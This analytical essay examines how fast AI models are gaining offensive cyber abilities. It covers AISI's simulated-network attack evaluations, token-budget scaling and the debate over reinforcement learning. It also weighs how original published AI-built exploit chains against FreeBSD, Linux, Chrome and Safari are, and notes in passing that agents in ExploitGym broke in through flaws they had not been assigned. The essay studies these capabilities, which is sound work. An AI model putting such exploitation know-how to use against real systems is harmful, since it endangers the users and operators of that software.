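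Neglect explains the solved Erdős problems better than it explains the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A website that catalogues about 1,000 of the questions Erdős left behind had some 380 marked as solved by September 2025, and people, AI or both solved roughly 50 more in early 2026. Many had probably received little attention. The Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions, and how many edges one must follow, at most, to get from one corner to another. On a cube the answer is three. The original conjecture said that a shape with n faces in d dimensions never needs more than n − d edges, and Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with a shape that needs 5% more. The polynomial version allowed much longer routes, as long as their length stayed below some polynomial in n and d. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes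 that researchers disagreed about whether it was true. Some of them therefore had reason to look for a counterexample, but an OpenAI model found one first, in November 2026.

Problems that seem to need a different kind of idea can be solved quickly too. In their October paper, Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why refuting another central assumption might require other techniques. That assumption concerns satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Trying every combination for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under the assumption no method can replace the 2 with any smaller number, even 1.99999. Before the month ended, OpenAI had refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic followed with its own paper, and two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's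 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Proofs that others can simplify within days tend to contain an idea people can grasp rather than depend on a mass of cases only a machine could check. But the simplified versions do not show whether the model reached the idea directly or after thousands of false starts.

Before most of these results, Tao had suggested the term "artificial general cleverness" for this kind of ability, in place of "artificial general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness"*). He means the ability to solve many kinds of complex problem by partly improvised methods, which may involve chance, brute computing power or tricks from the training data. Tao doubts that this amounts to true intelligence, but thinks it can succeed at many tasks, especially when strict checks filter out wrong answers.

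The description fits exploit development closely, since a working exploit is an improvised solution that has passed a strict check. It is less helpful for judging how far AI can go, because Tao's distinction concerns how a system reaches its answers. In the results of 2026, cleverness in this sense was enough to settle questions that leading experts had spent years on. Knowing that an AI's method was not truly intelligent therefore does little to help a defender.

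### Where exploits differ from proofs

Lean rejects any proof step that does not follow from the axioms. An exploit, by contrast, succeeds because a real computer departs from the rules its programmers had in mind, and sometimes from rules that nobody had thought to write down. Rowhammer, for example, depends on physical effects that a description of the program leaves out. Theorem proving therefore has no close counterpart to the most radical discoveries in security, and a model's success at proofs is weak evidence about its chances of making such a discovery.

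An attacker's usual target is also easier than a famous conjecture. Everyone who has tried to prove the conjecture has got stuck, and a mathematician who wants to settle it cannot substitute another. An attacker can generally try a different flaw if the first leads nowhere, as agents in ExploitGym did when they broke in through flaws they had not been assigned. Many attackers can also switch to a different program. They need only one target on which known techniques still work, so even a model that could never settle an old conjecture might build many exploits.

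A theorem also stays proved, and one good idea can settle many related questions at once, as the refutation of the 3SUM assumption did. Most exploits work only against particular versions of one program and stop working once the developer fixes the flaw. Attackers therefore have less reason to look for general methods, although a new way to bypass a common mitigation would be worth the effort.

Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed needless parts from Claude's argument and rewrote it so that others could follow it, which showed which step was new. An exploit with thirty pointless steps gives the attacker the same access as an elegant one, so unless a defender captures it and takes it apart, nobody has a reason to simplify it, and any new idea in it may go unnoticed.

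## Whether better models or more computing explain the gains

AI agents may have become better at hacking because their models improved, or because people now let them run for longer. A tester can separate the two causes by running one model with several token budgets and several models with the same budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done both. If wide search explains the gains, an older model with enough extra tokens should catch up with a newer one.

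### Two simulated networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how well seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could attack two simulated networks. The Last Ones is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise, and Cooling Tower is an industrial control system that takes seven.

With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the token budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no technical skill from the person running the agent. The best run completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six hours. On the industrial network, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

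Two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same number. The difference of about six steps is roughly what Opus 4.6 had gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. AISI didn't test beyond 100 million tokens, but if Opus 4.6 had kept improving at that rate, it would have needed about a billion per attempt to match Mythos Preview's average.

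AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the company network could be luck. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck there in the ordinary office computers, before reaching the industrial equipment.

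*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found that by the summer the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on the company network. With the same limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 17 steps, more than 11 behind the leaders, and finished once in ten attempts. That put it about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older. GLM-5.2, the strongest model with downloadable weights a month earlier, averaged 11.

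AISI's newest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Since both models succeeded in every completed run, the newer one was better only in being faster and cheaper.

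GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. That suggests the models' abilities had changed, though it does not show what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done with a much larger budget.

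### Why each gain costs more than the last

AISI describes the gains from larger token budgets as log-linear, which means each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 gained roughly six steps on the company network from a tenfold increase, or about 1.8 per doubling. At that rate, it would average about 11.6 steps with 20 million tokens and 13.4 with 40 million, so each further step requires increasing the total number of tokens by nearly half. Fuzzers show the same pattern, finding a roughly constant number of additional flaws each time the number of machines doubles.

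Costs are growing from a low base, though. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. They gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on private sets of hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford one.

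Most evaluations had used small computing budgets because older models got little from large ones. Those models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and could not plan far ahead. AISI and Irregular saw this change with models released from November 2025 onwards.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that the log-linear pattern arises because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. If a task would take a person ten times as long, the agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets the agent complete some longer tasks. If the number of tasks that need 1 million to 10 million tokens equals the number that need 10 million to 100 million, each tenfold increase in the budget will add the same amount to the success rate.

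This relation held even when AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. That suggests much of the token use comes from work the task requires, such as reading files and running programs, rather than from abandoned attempts. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Heelan took continued gains from larger budgets as evidence that tokens now limit exploit development. That may well be right, but the gains do not show that agents use the extra tokens to try alternatives. An agent may need a large budget because the task involves a lot of work.

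Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended this length from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to 14 hours for the best models at the time. Over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget than at the smaller one.

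Better models gain more from added computing, so nobody can divide the gains into fixed shares from each. Two models that perform similarly with 2.5 million tokens may perform very differently with 50 million. This is expected if insight is a form of search, because an attacker who discards bad options early gets further with each increase in the token budget. But a newer model may also gain more because it makes fewer fatal mistakes during a long run.

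Models have improved quickly even with a fixed token limit. AISI limited the models it tested to 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated in February 2026 that the length of task they could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. Their improvement cannot have come from a larger token allowance, though their developers may have used far more computing to train them. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

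### New tasks and more reliable success

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve, reliability is how often it solves them, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. The data included 71 hacking puzzles that each of ten models attempted five times.

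On these puzzles, newer models solved more tasks (reach), solved them more often (reliability), and used fewer tokens on the same tasks (efficiency). The gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder puzzles. Across the six benchmarks in the analysis, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency, so most of the improvement came from those two.

However, the boundary between reach and reliability depends on the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if the model solved it at least twice in five attempts, to rule out lucky successes. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would meet that standard only 8% of the time, while one with a 60% chance would meet it 91% of the time. Training that raised a model's chance from 10% to 60% would therefore usually make the task appear newly within reach, even though the earlier model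 could already solve it occasionally.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one attempt of that length or ten attempts of a million tokens each. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has learned and correct its mistakes. Separate attempts let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit to a bad approach early.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five benchmarks, keeping the total budget the same. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. The gains were much smaller on two software benchmarks. Success rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, where they change existing programs. These smaller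 gains appeared only near the largest budgets, because short attempts often ended before the agent had made enough progress.

The comparison did not include hacking tasks, but an attack on a network has more in common with the software benchmarks. The agent works in an environment where its earlier actions have lasting effects, and it loses that progress if it starts again.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget among several attempts. On a set of 12 hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This may be partly because newer models succeed more often on the first attempt, which leaves less to gain from a second. Still, the trend counts against Ptacek's picture of an agent as a slot machine, because as models improve, an attacker gains more by letting one run continue than by starting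 another.

Long runs eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with independent samples using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. If one side submits the best of ten answers from a model and the other submits a single answer from the same model, each of the 11 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins ten times for every loss. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 points each time the budget grows tenfold.

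The four agent systems in the study kept improving as runs grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. But the gains from each tenfold increase peaked and then declined, until extending a run improved results no faster than adding independent attempts would. An attacker with a very large budget would therefore probably do best with many fairly long attempts.

### How much depends on feedback

AISI reports that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points.

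They also tested feedback on the five benchmarks by letting the model submit multiple answers, either with or without being told whether each was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks. In two of those three, agents can run programs and see the results, so they may have had less need for the grader's feedback.

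The runs without feedback also support antirez's objection that a model has a limited number of different things to try. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On four of the five benchmarks, 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback ended this way, with tokens left over. On TerminalBench, where there is more to explore, 34% of the runs used the whole token budget.

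Extra computing may help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker soon finds out whether an exploit works, while a defender investigating an incident may never learn whether the conclusion was right. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

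### Rare abilities and missing ones

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is only about 1%, and if each has no chance, it stays zero. After 100 failures, an observer therefore cannot tell whether a model succeeds rarely or cannot succeed at all.

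AI researchers have run into this problem while debating whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already had more often. In RLVR, an automatic test determines which of a model's attempts training should strengthen. Companies have used it to make models much better at mathematics and programming.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the originals.

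For example, suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1% before training. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B.

| | Average success in one attempt | Average success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks eight times as good as the original when each gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model can solve only problem A.

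*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RLVR tends to stay within the original model's limits. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to reinforce, so the model learns least from the problems it can't yet solve. The paper argues that a curriculum can extend these limits by controlling which problems the model practises on and when. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise holds that RLVR mainly changes how often a model produces outputs it was already capable of, unless training includes attempts from outside the model.

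Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute this. They followed individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some it had previously failed in 256 attempts. The overall score hid these gains because even more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model's score with 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

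But 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so some of the problems that seemed newly solvable may have been solvable before, only rarely. More attempts would lower that limit, but never to zero. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where to draw the line between a rare success and a new ability, and no experiment can locate that line exactly.

In a small study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. They planted errors in worked solutions and tested whether simple detectors could recognise them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, so training had not made the model's internal representation of errors any clearer. Results from a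 model this small may not apply to one that can attack a browser.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right, and its argument applies to exploit chains. The chance of completing a chain is the product of the chances of completing its steps. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 40% of the time, it completes the whole chain in about 0.01% of attempts. If training raises each figure to 80%, it completes the chain in about 11% of attempts, roughly a thousand times as often. The chain would have seemed impossible before training and fairly routine afterwards, even though every step was already within the model's ability.

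Whether a rare ability is more useful to an attacker than a missing one depends mostly on money. At $10 per run, producing one working chain would cost an average of $100,000 with a model that succeeds in 0.01% of runs, and about $90 with one that succeeds in 11%. A state could afford either, but a small criminal group would probably see only failures from the first model.

### Two exploits and 181

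The Firefox comparison in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview is the best-known evidence that a better model explains the gains. Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview wrote 181. If both models made a similar number of attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often.

Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, so it had some chance of exploiting at least the easiest flaws. Running it 90 times as often might have produced as many successes as Mythos Preview had, though perhaps all against the same one or two flaws. Longer runs would probably have helped less. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 found almost nothing new after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview kept producing exploits for hours. The Firefox comparison counts attempts, not tokens, so Mythos Preview may have used more computing per attempt.

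Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute its skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This fits the idea that a model can become far better at long chains by becoming somewhat better at every step. It also means that the dispute about RLVR covers only part of the difference between the two models, which may also differ in size and training text.

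Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI considers this clear evidence of a large advance.

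Some early comparisons had shown little difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to testers using an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. But the index does not fully separate the effects of better models and more computing either. It mostly uses the success rate from a single attempt, which can cost several times as much with one model as with another. In ExploitBench, a run of Mythos Preview cost four times as much as a run of GPT-5.5.

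### Whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws

Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

But Anthropic had also promised the organisations up to $100 million in credits for running the model. If they had spent that much on earlier models, they might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI could not compare the best models at equal cost, because no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was still hard enough to tell them apart. It concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws. The model's skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working exploit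 proves that a flaw is real.

Later comparisons of successive models are also mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the newer model cost about the same or slightly more per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a clearer improvement from the next model. GPT-6 Astra solved all of a set of short challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85%. On challenges that tested whether the models could evade detection, their scores were almost equal, at 52% and 51%.

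A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, seems to favour the sceptics. People and several AI tools had already examined curl's code thoroughly. The scan produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

One scan of one program is limited evidence, and curl was an unusually difficult test. Earlier tools had found the easier flaws and developers had fixed them, so Mythos Preview could find only those that remained. A tool that scans a program second will look worse than the first because the flaws both could have found are already fixed.

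Epoch AI suggested that earlier AI tools may have already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true, but other flaws remained. After the maintainers fixed the flaw Mythos Preview had found, AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, scanned the code and found six more that received entries in the public catalogue.

### Small models shown the right code

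AISLE also claims more broadly that small, inexpensive models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, the ability to understand such flaws was already widespread, and Anthropic's main contribution was to pay for a large search. AISLE gave eight models the relevant pieces of code and asked them to look for problems. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully recognised the OpenBSD flaw, which Carlini and colleagues had described as much subtler.

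Critics objected that AISLE had removed the hardest part of the job. Mythos Preview received a program and a general request to find a vulnerability, while the small models received a short extract, some background and hints about what to check. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, followed Anthropic's method more closely by giving several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

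AISLE replied that a harness can do the narrowing by dividing a program into small pieces, adding the relevant background to each and having an inexpensive model examine them all. In a follow-up experiment, AISLE used such a harness to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with small models, but it did not report doing the same for the OpenBSD flaw. The reply has some merit, because even Anthropic's harness ranked the files and assigned one to each copy of the model. A model that can recognise a flaw when shown the right code can find it through wide search if someone pays to run the model on all the code.

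But searching every part of a program also produces false alarms. Suppose a program divides into 10,000 pieces, only one of which has a serious flaw. If a small model flags 90% of flawed pieces and 5% of sound ones, it will probably find the flaw, but it will also flag about 500 sound pieces. Someone then has to check every flagged piece, which a stronger model might do by trying to exploit each one. The cheapest good search could therefore use a small model to flag possible flaws and a large one to confirm them. AISLE tested whether small models could recognise flaws and reason about exploiting them, but did not have them build working exploits, the task on which Epoch AI found the clearest advance.

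AISLE benefits commercially if a good harness matters more than access to the most expensive model, and Anthropic benefits if the reverse is true. The six flaws in curl are stronger evidence than the experiment with extracts, because AISLE's system had to find them itself and the maintainers accepted them as real. A critic suggested that AISLE had an advantage because it had been scanning curl continuously for months. The company replied that it had found the six in a new scan of the corrected code, and that both systems run many analyses in parallel, so neither had only one try. This answers the criticism well, but it leaves open whether AISLE's success came from its harness, the models inside it or the amount it spent. The six flaws are also weak evidence of what the small models in the experiment could do, because the commercial system found them.

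## Whether published AI exploit chains contain new techniques

Success rates measure how often agents can break into software, but not whether they needed new ideas to do it. Judging that requires examining individual exploits, which is difficult for outsiders. The companies that built most of the published chains also wrote the main accounts of them, and they withhold details while a flaw remains unpatched.

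### How original human attackers are

New ideas are rare in human attacks too. Stone, then at Project Zero, Google's team for studying zero-days, counted only two novel exploits among the 58 zero-days from 2021, and at least half of the zero-days from early 2022 were variants of patched flaws. If AI-built exploits contained new ideas as rarely as the 2021 zero-days, a collection of 20 would have about a 50% chance of containing none. The chance is probably higher, because both of Stone's novel cases belonged to one attack, FORCEDENTRY, which suggests that new ideas cluster. A short list of AI-built chains with nothing new in them would therefore resemble the human record.

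FORCEDENTRY is an example of a new technique. Its makers used the simple logical operations of an old image format to build a small computer inside the phone's image decoder. The format has no programming language, so nobody expected an attacker to run elaborate calculations there. The result closely matches the accidental computer in Dullien's theory, so even this technique had a precedent. A catalogue of only the kinds of flaw involved would list an ordinary integer overflow and omit the new technique.

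Analysts could recognise the idea because they obtained a copy of the attack, took it apart and published what they found. Few AI-built chains have been analysed this way by anyone outside the company that made them.

### The Mythos Preview chains of April 2026

When Carlini and colleagues announced what Mythos Preview could do, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. The most fully documented zero-day was a 17-year-old overflow flaw in FreeBSD, in which a message too long for the space reserved for it overwrites neighbouring memory. The model's exploit lets anyone on the internet take complete control, without logging in, of a server that shares files in a certain way. A person asked the model to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits that would help rank them, and it then worked alone for several hours.

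Carlini and colleagues call the exploit "rather standard". It rearranges fragments of code already in the system so that they do something else, a method attackers have used for many years. The model still had to use some judgement to prune the search a little. An attacker might have had to guess one value from about 4.3 billion possibilities, but the model worked out how to deduce most of it and needed only a few guesses.

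An independent security company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. The newer model's advance was therefore doing it without help, not having an idea that people or earlier models couldn't have had. The flaw is a new instance of a known bug class, and the exploit is at most a new combination of known techniques.

The Linux chains are harder to assess. They combined flaws that reveal protected memory with flaws that overwrite it, and they gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Mythos Preview found and linked the flaws itself. But most of the flaws were unpatched or only just patched in April, so Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash of each report or exploit instead of the document itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can later produce a different file with the same code. Carlini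 and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. They acknowledge that a hash reveals nothing about a file's contents, which could even be empty, so it cannot help anyone judge how original an exploit was.

People played a larger part in the most severe browser attacks. In several browsers, Mythos Preview found the flaws and built primitives for reading and writing memory without help. Researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more damaging. One attack let a malicious website read a visitor's data from another site, such as a bank. Another added two more exploits, so that visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker write to the core of the operating system. Carlini and colleagues do not explain which ideas the researchers contributed at that stage. The 181 Firefox exploits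 were not complete chains, because they ran in a test program without the browser's sandbox.

Carlini and colleagues described two exploits for old Linux flaws to illustrate work they could not yet reveal. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues then chose the two exploits they thought best demonstrated its abilities.

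The first exploit used a flaw that changes single bits of memory to give an ordinary user full control. It took half a day and cost under $1,000. The second combined a flaw that reads memory one byte at a time with an unrelated memory flaw, and took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A mitigation blocked access to most of the target data, so the model completed the attack using only the kinds of memory that the mitigation doesn't protect. This was resourceful, but it exploited gaps in the mitigation's coverage and did not break the mitigation in general.

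Carlini and colleagues describe one step in the first exploit as "clever" and a central step in the second as standard practice. They also write that they are not kernel developers and would be surprised if their explanations were right in every detail. This makes them less reliable judges of novelty, because recognising a new kernel technique requires knowing the old ones very well. It doesn't cast doubt on whether the exploits work, since anyone can test that by running them. Until specialists say otherwise, both exploits are best treated as new combinations of known techniques.

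Anthropic calls exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" and says that Mythos Preview used well-understood techniques, though the flaws and the ways it chained them were new. It adds that most people who write exploits don't invent techniques either. This assessment deserves some weight because Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound original. It is not conclusive, however, because Anthropic also says that the zero-day exploits it could discuss were the simplest ones.

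### Remembered solutions and remembered techniques

A model may also succeed by recalling published exploits. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the two exploits they describe, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for zero-days. But they withheld the zero-day exploits, so outsiders could not compare the two sets.

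Anthropic has since tested Mythos Preview on more patches. The model built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches without help. It also turned eight of 21 Windows kernel patches into full chains that gave a low-privilege user complete control, even though Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. Security researchers have had less time to write about recent patches, so the Firefox exploits are less likely to be copies of published work. A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, so these tests measure exploitation much more than discovery.

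If a model has read a walkthrough for the exact flaw it is attacking, its success may be little more than copying and does not support a claim of novelty. If the flaw is new but the technique is familiar, the model still has to notice that the technique applies, adapt it to the program and combine it with the other steps. The result can be a new instance or a new combination, the first two levels of novelty, but not a new technique. To reach that third level, a model must produce a technique it could not have read about.

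The security firm Rival Security argues that the FreeBSD flaw matches one published long before. Carlini and colleagues had reasoned that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine" because nobody had reported the flaw before. But a flaw that nobody had reported in FreeBSD could still be nearly the same as one already reported elsewhere.

A match with an older flaw makes the discovery less original than it first appeared, and how much less depends on how close the match is. Finding a flaw in copied code takes little more than recognition, but if two programmers made a similar mistake independently, the model has to recognise the similarity despite the differences between their programs. The discovery is just as useful to an attacker either way. People also had 17 years to make the same connection with FreeBSD, and apparently nobody reported it. The model also could not have learned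 from an old description of the flaw how to exploit it on FreeBSD, where success depended on several defences happening not to apply.

Models may also reuse the same methods. *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research*, by calysteon, compares two projects that used Opus 4.6 on unrelated targets. In Anthropic's test, the model worked alone with a set of crashing inputs and a verifier, and had about 350 attempts. In the other project, calysteon worked interactively with the model, which read a browser engine's source code, identified flaws and gradually built proofs of concept. The vulnerabilities were different, but the exploitation methods matched "almost step for step".

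The simplest explanation is that the model had learned a standard method and applied it twice. Another possibility is that JavaScript engines are so similar that any competent attacker would arrive at that method. A researcher could test this by giving the same flaws to several models and several people. If they all used the same method, it would come more from the targets than from the model's memory. The two projects are also not a fair sample of how often the model repeats itself, since calysteon wrote about them because they matched.

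Such repetition means an attacker gains less from extra runs, which is the limit antirez described. It also helps defenders, because one mitigation against a repeated method could make many exploits fail.

### Five attacks from an unreleased model

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks built with an internal research model over several months. All require little or no action by the victim. The table draws on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), which compared Anthropic's account with the vendors' public records.

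| Target | Outcome | Condition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs the attacker's code outside the browser's sandbox | The victim opens a web page | October 2026 |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites where the victim is signed in | The victim opens a web page | June 2026 |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone | Fixed, according to Anthropic, but with no public record |
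| Windows | Crashes a server repeatedly | The server uses HTTP/3, a recent web protocol | April 2026 |
| Linux | Gives complete control over the network without a login | The server accepts multipath TCP, which spreads a connection over several routes | October 2026 |

The Chrome attack is the clearest example of a chain. It linked four flaws: a memory corruption in V8, an escape from V8's own sandbox, a race condition that exposed protected memory, and a use-after-free in Chrome's sign-in feature. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already freed. All four flaws are of long-established kinds, so the chain looks like a new combination, although any of the four exploits could use a new technique that a short description would not show.

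Google and Apple both credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, which confirms that many of the flaws were real. Anthropic says it reported 62 high- or critical-severity flaws to Google, including 13 sandbox escapes, and that Google had fixed them all by the October release. Google's release notes credit "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" for some of these. The catalogue entry for the Windows flaw does not include a finder's name.

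These records do not show how much of the work the model did. Anthropic refers to "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" but, as The Hacker News points out, does not say what people did at each step. This matters because a single suggestion from an expert, such as which component to examine, could supply the idea that makes a chain possible.

Two of the five attacks may be older than October. The April announcement included hashes for a smartphone lock-screen bypass and for a remote attack that crashes an operating system. The Android and Windows attacks fit those descriptions, and Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in April. If these are the same discoveries, Anthropic had already made them by April, so they are weaker evidence of what changed afterwards.

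The Linux attack matters most of the five to the question of novelty. In April, the Linux kernel's layered defences stopped Mythos Preview from exploiting any flaw over a network. By October, a newer model had taken complete control of a server remotely. It may have found a flaw in a place where those defences did not apply, as happened with FreeBSD, which would fit the search view. Or it may have found a new way past defences that did apply, which would be at least a new technique. Experts in Linux exploitation could tell which happened by examining the finished exploit and checking whether its method would work with other flaws.

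### XBOW's chain against Chrome

XBOW, a security company that builds AI hacking agents, produced a complete exploit chain for Chrome with a model that anyone could use. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes three flaws, one each in V8's compiler, the code that decodes animated images, and the program that handles Chrome's crashes. Together they let a web page run code on a Windows computer outside the browser's sandbox. Google paid $250,000, its first full-chain reward under rules introduced in April 2026.

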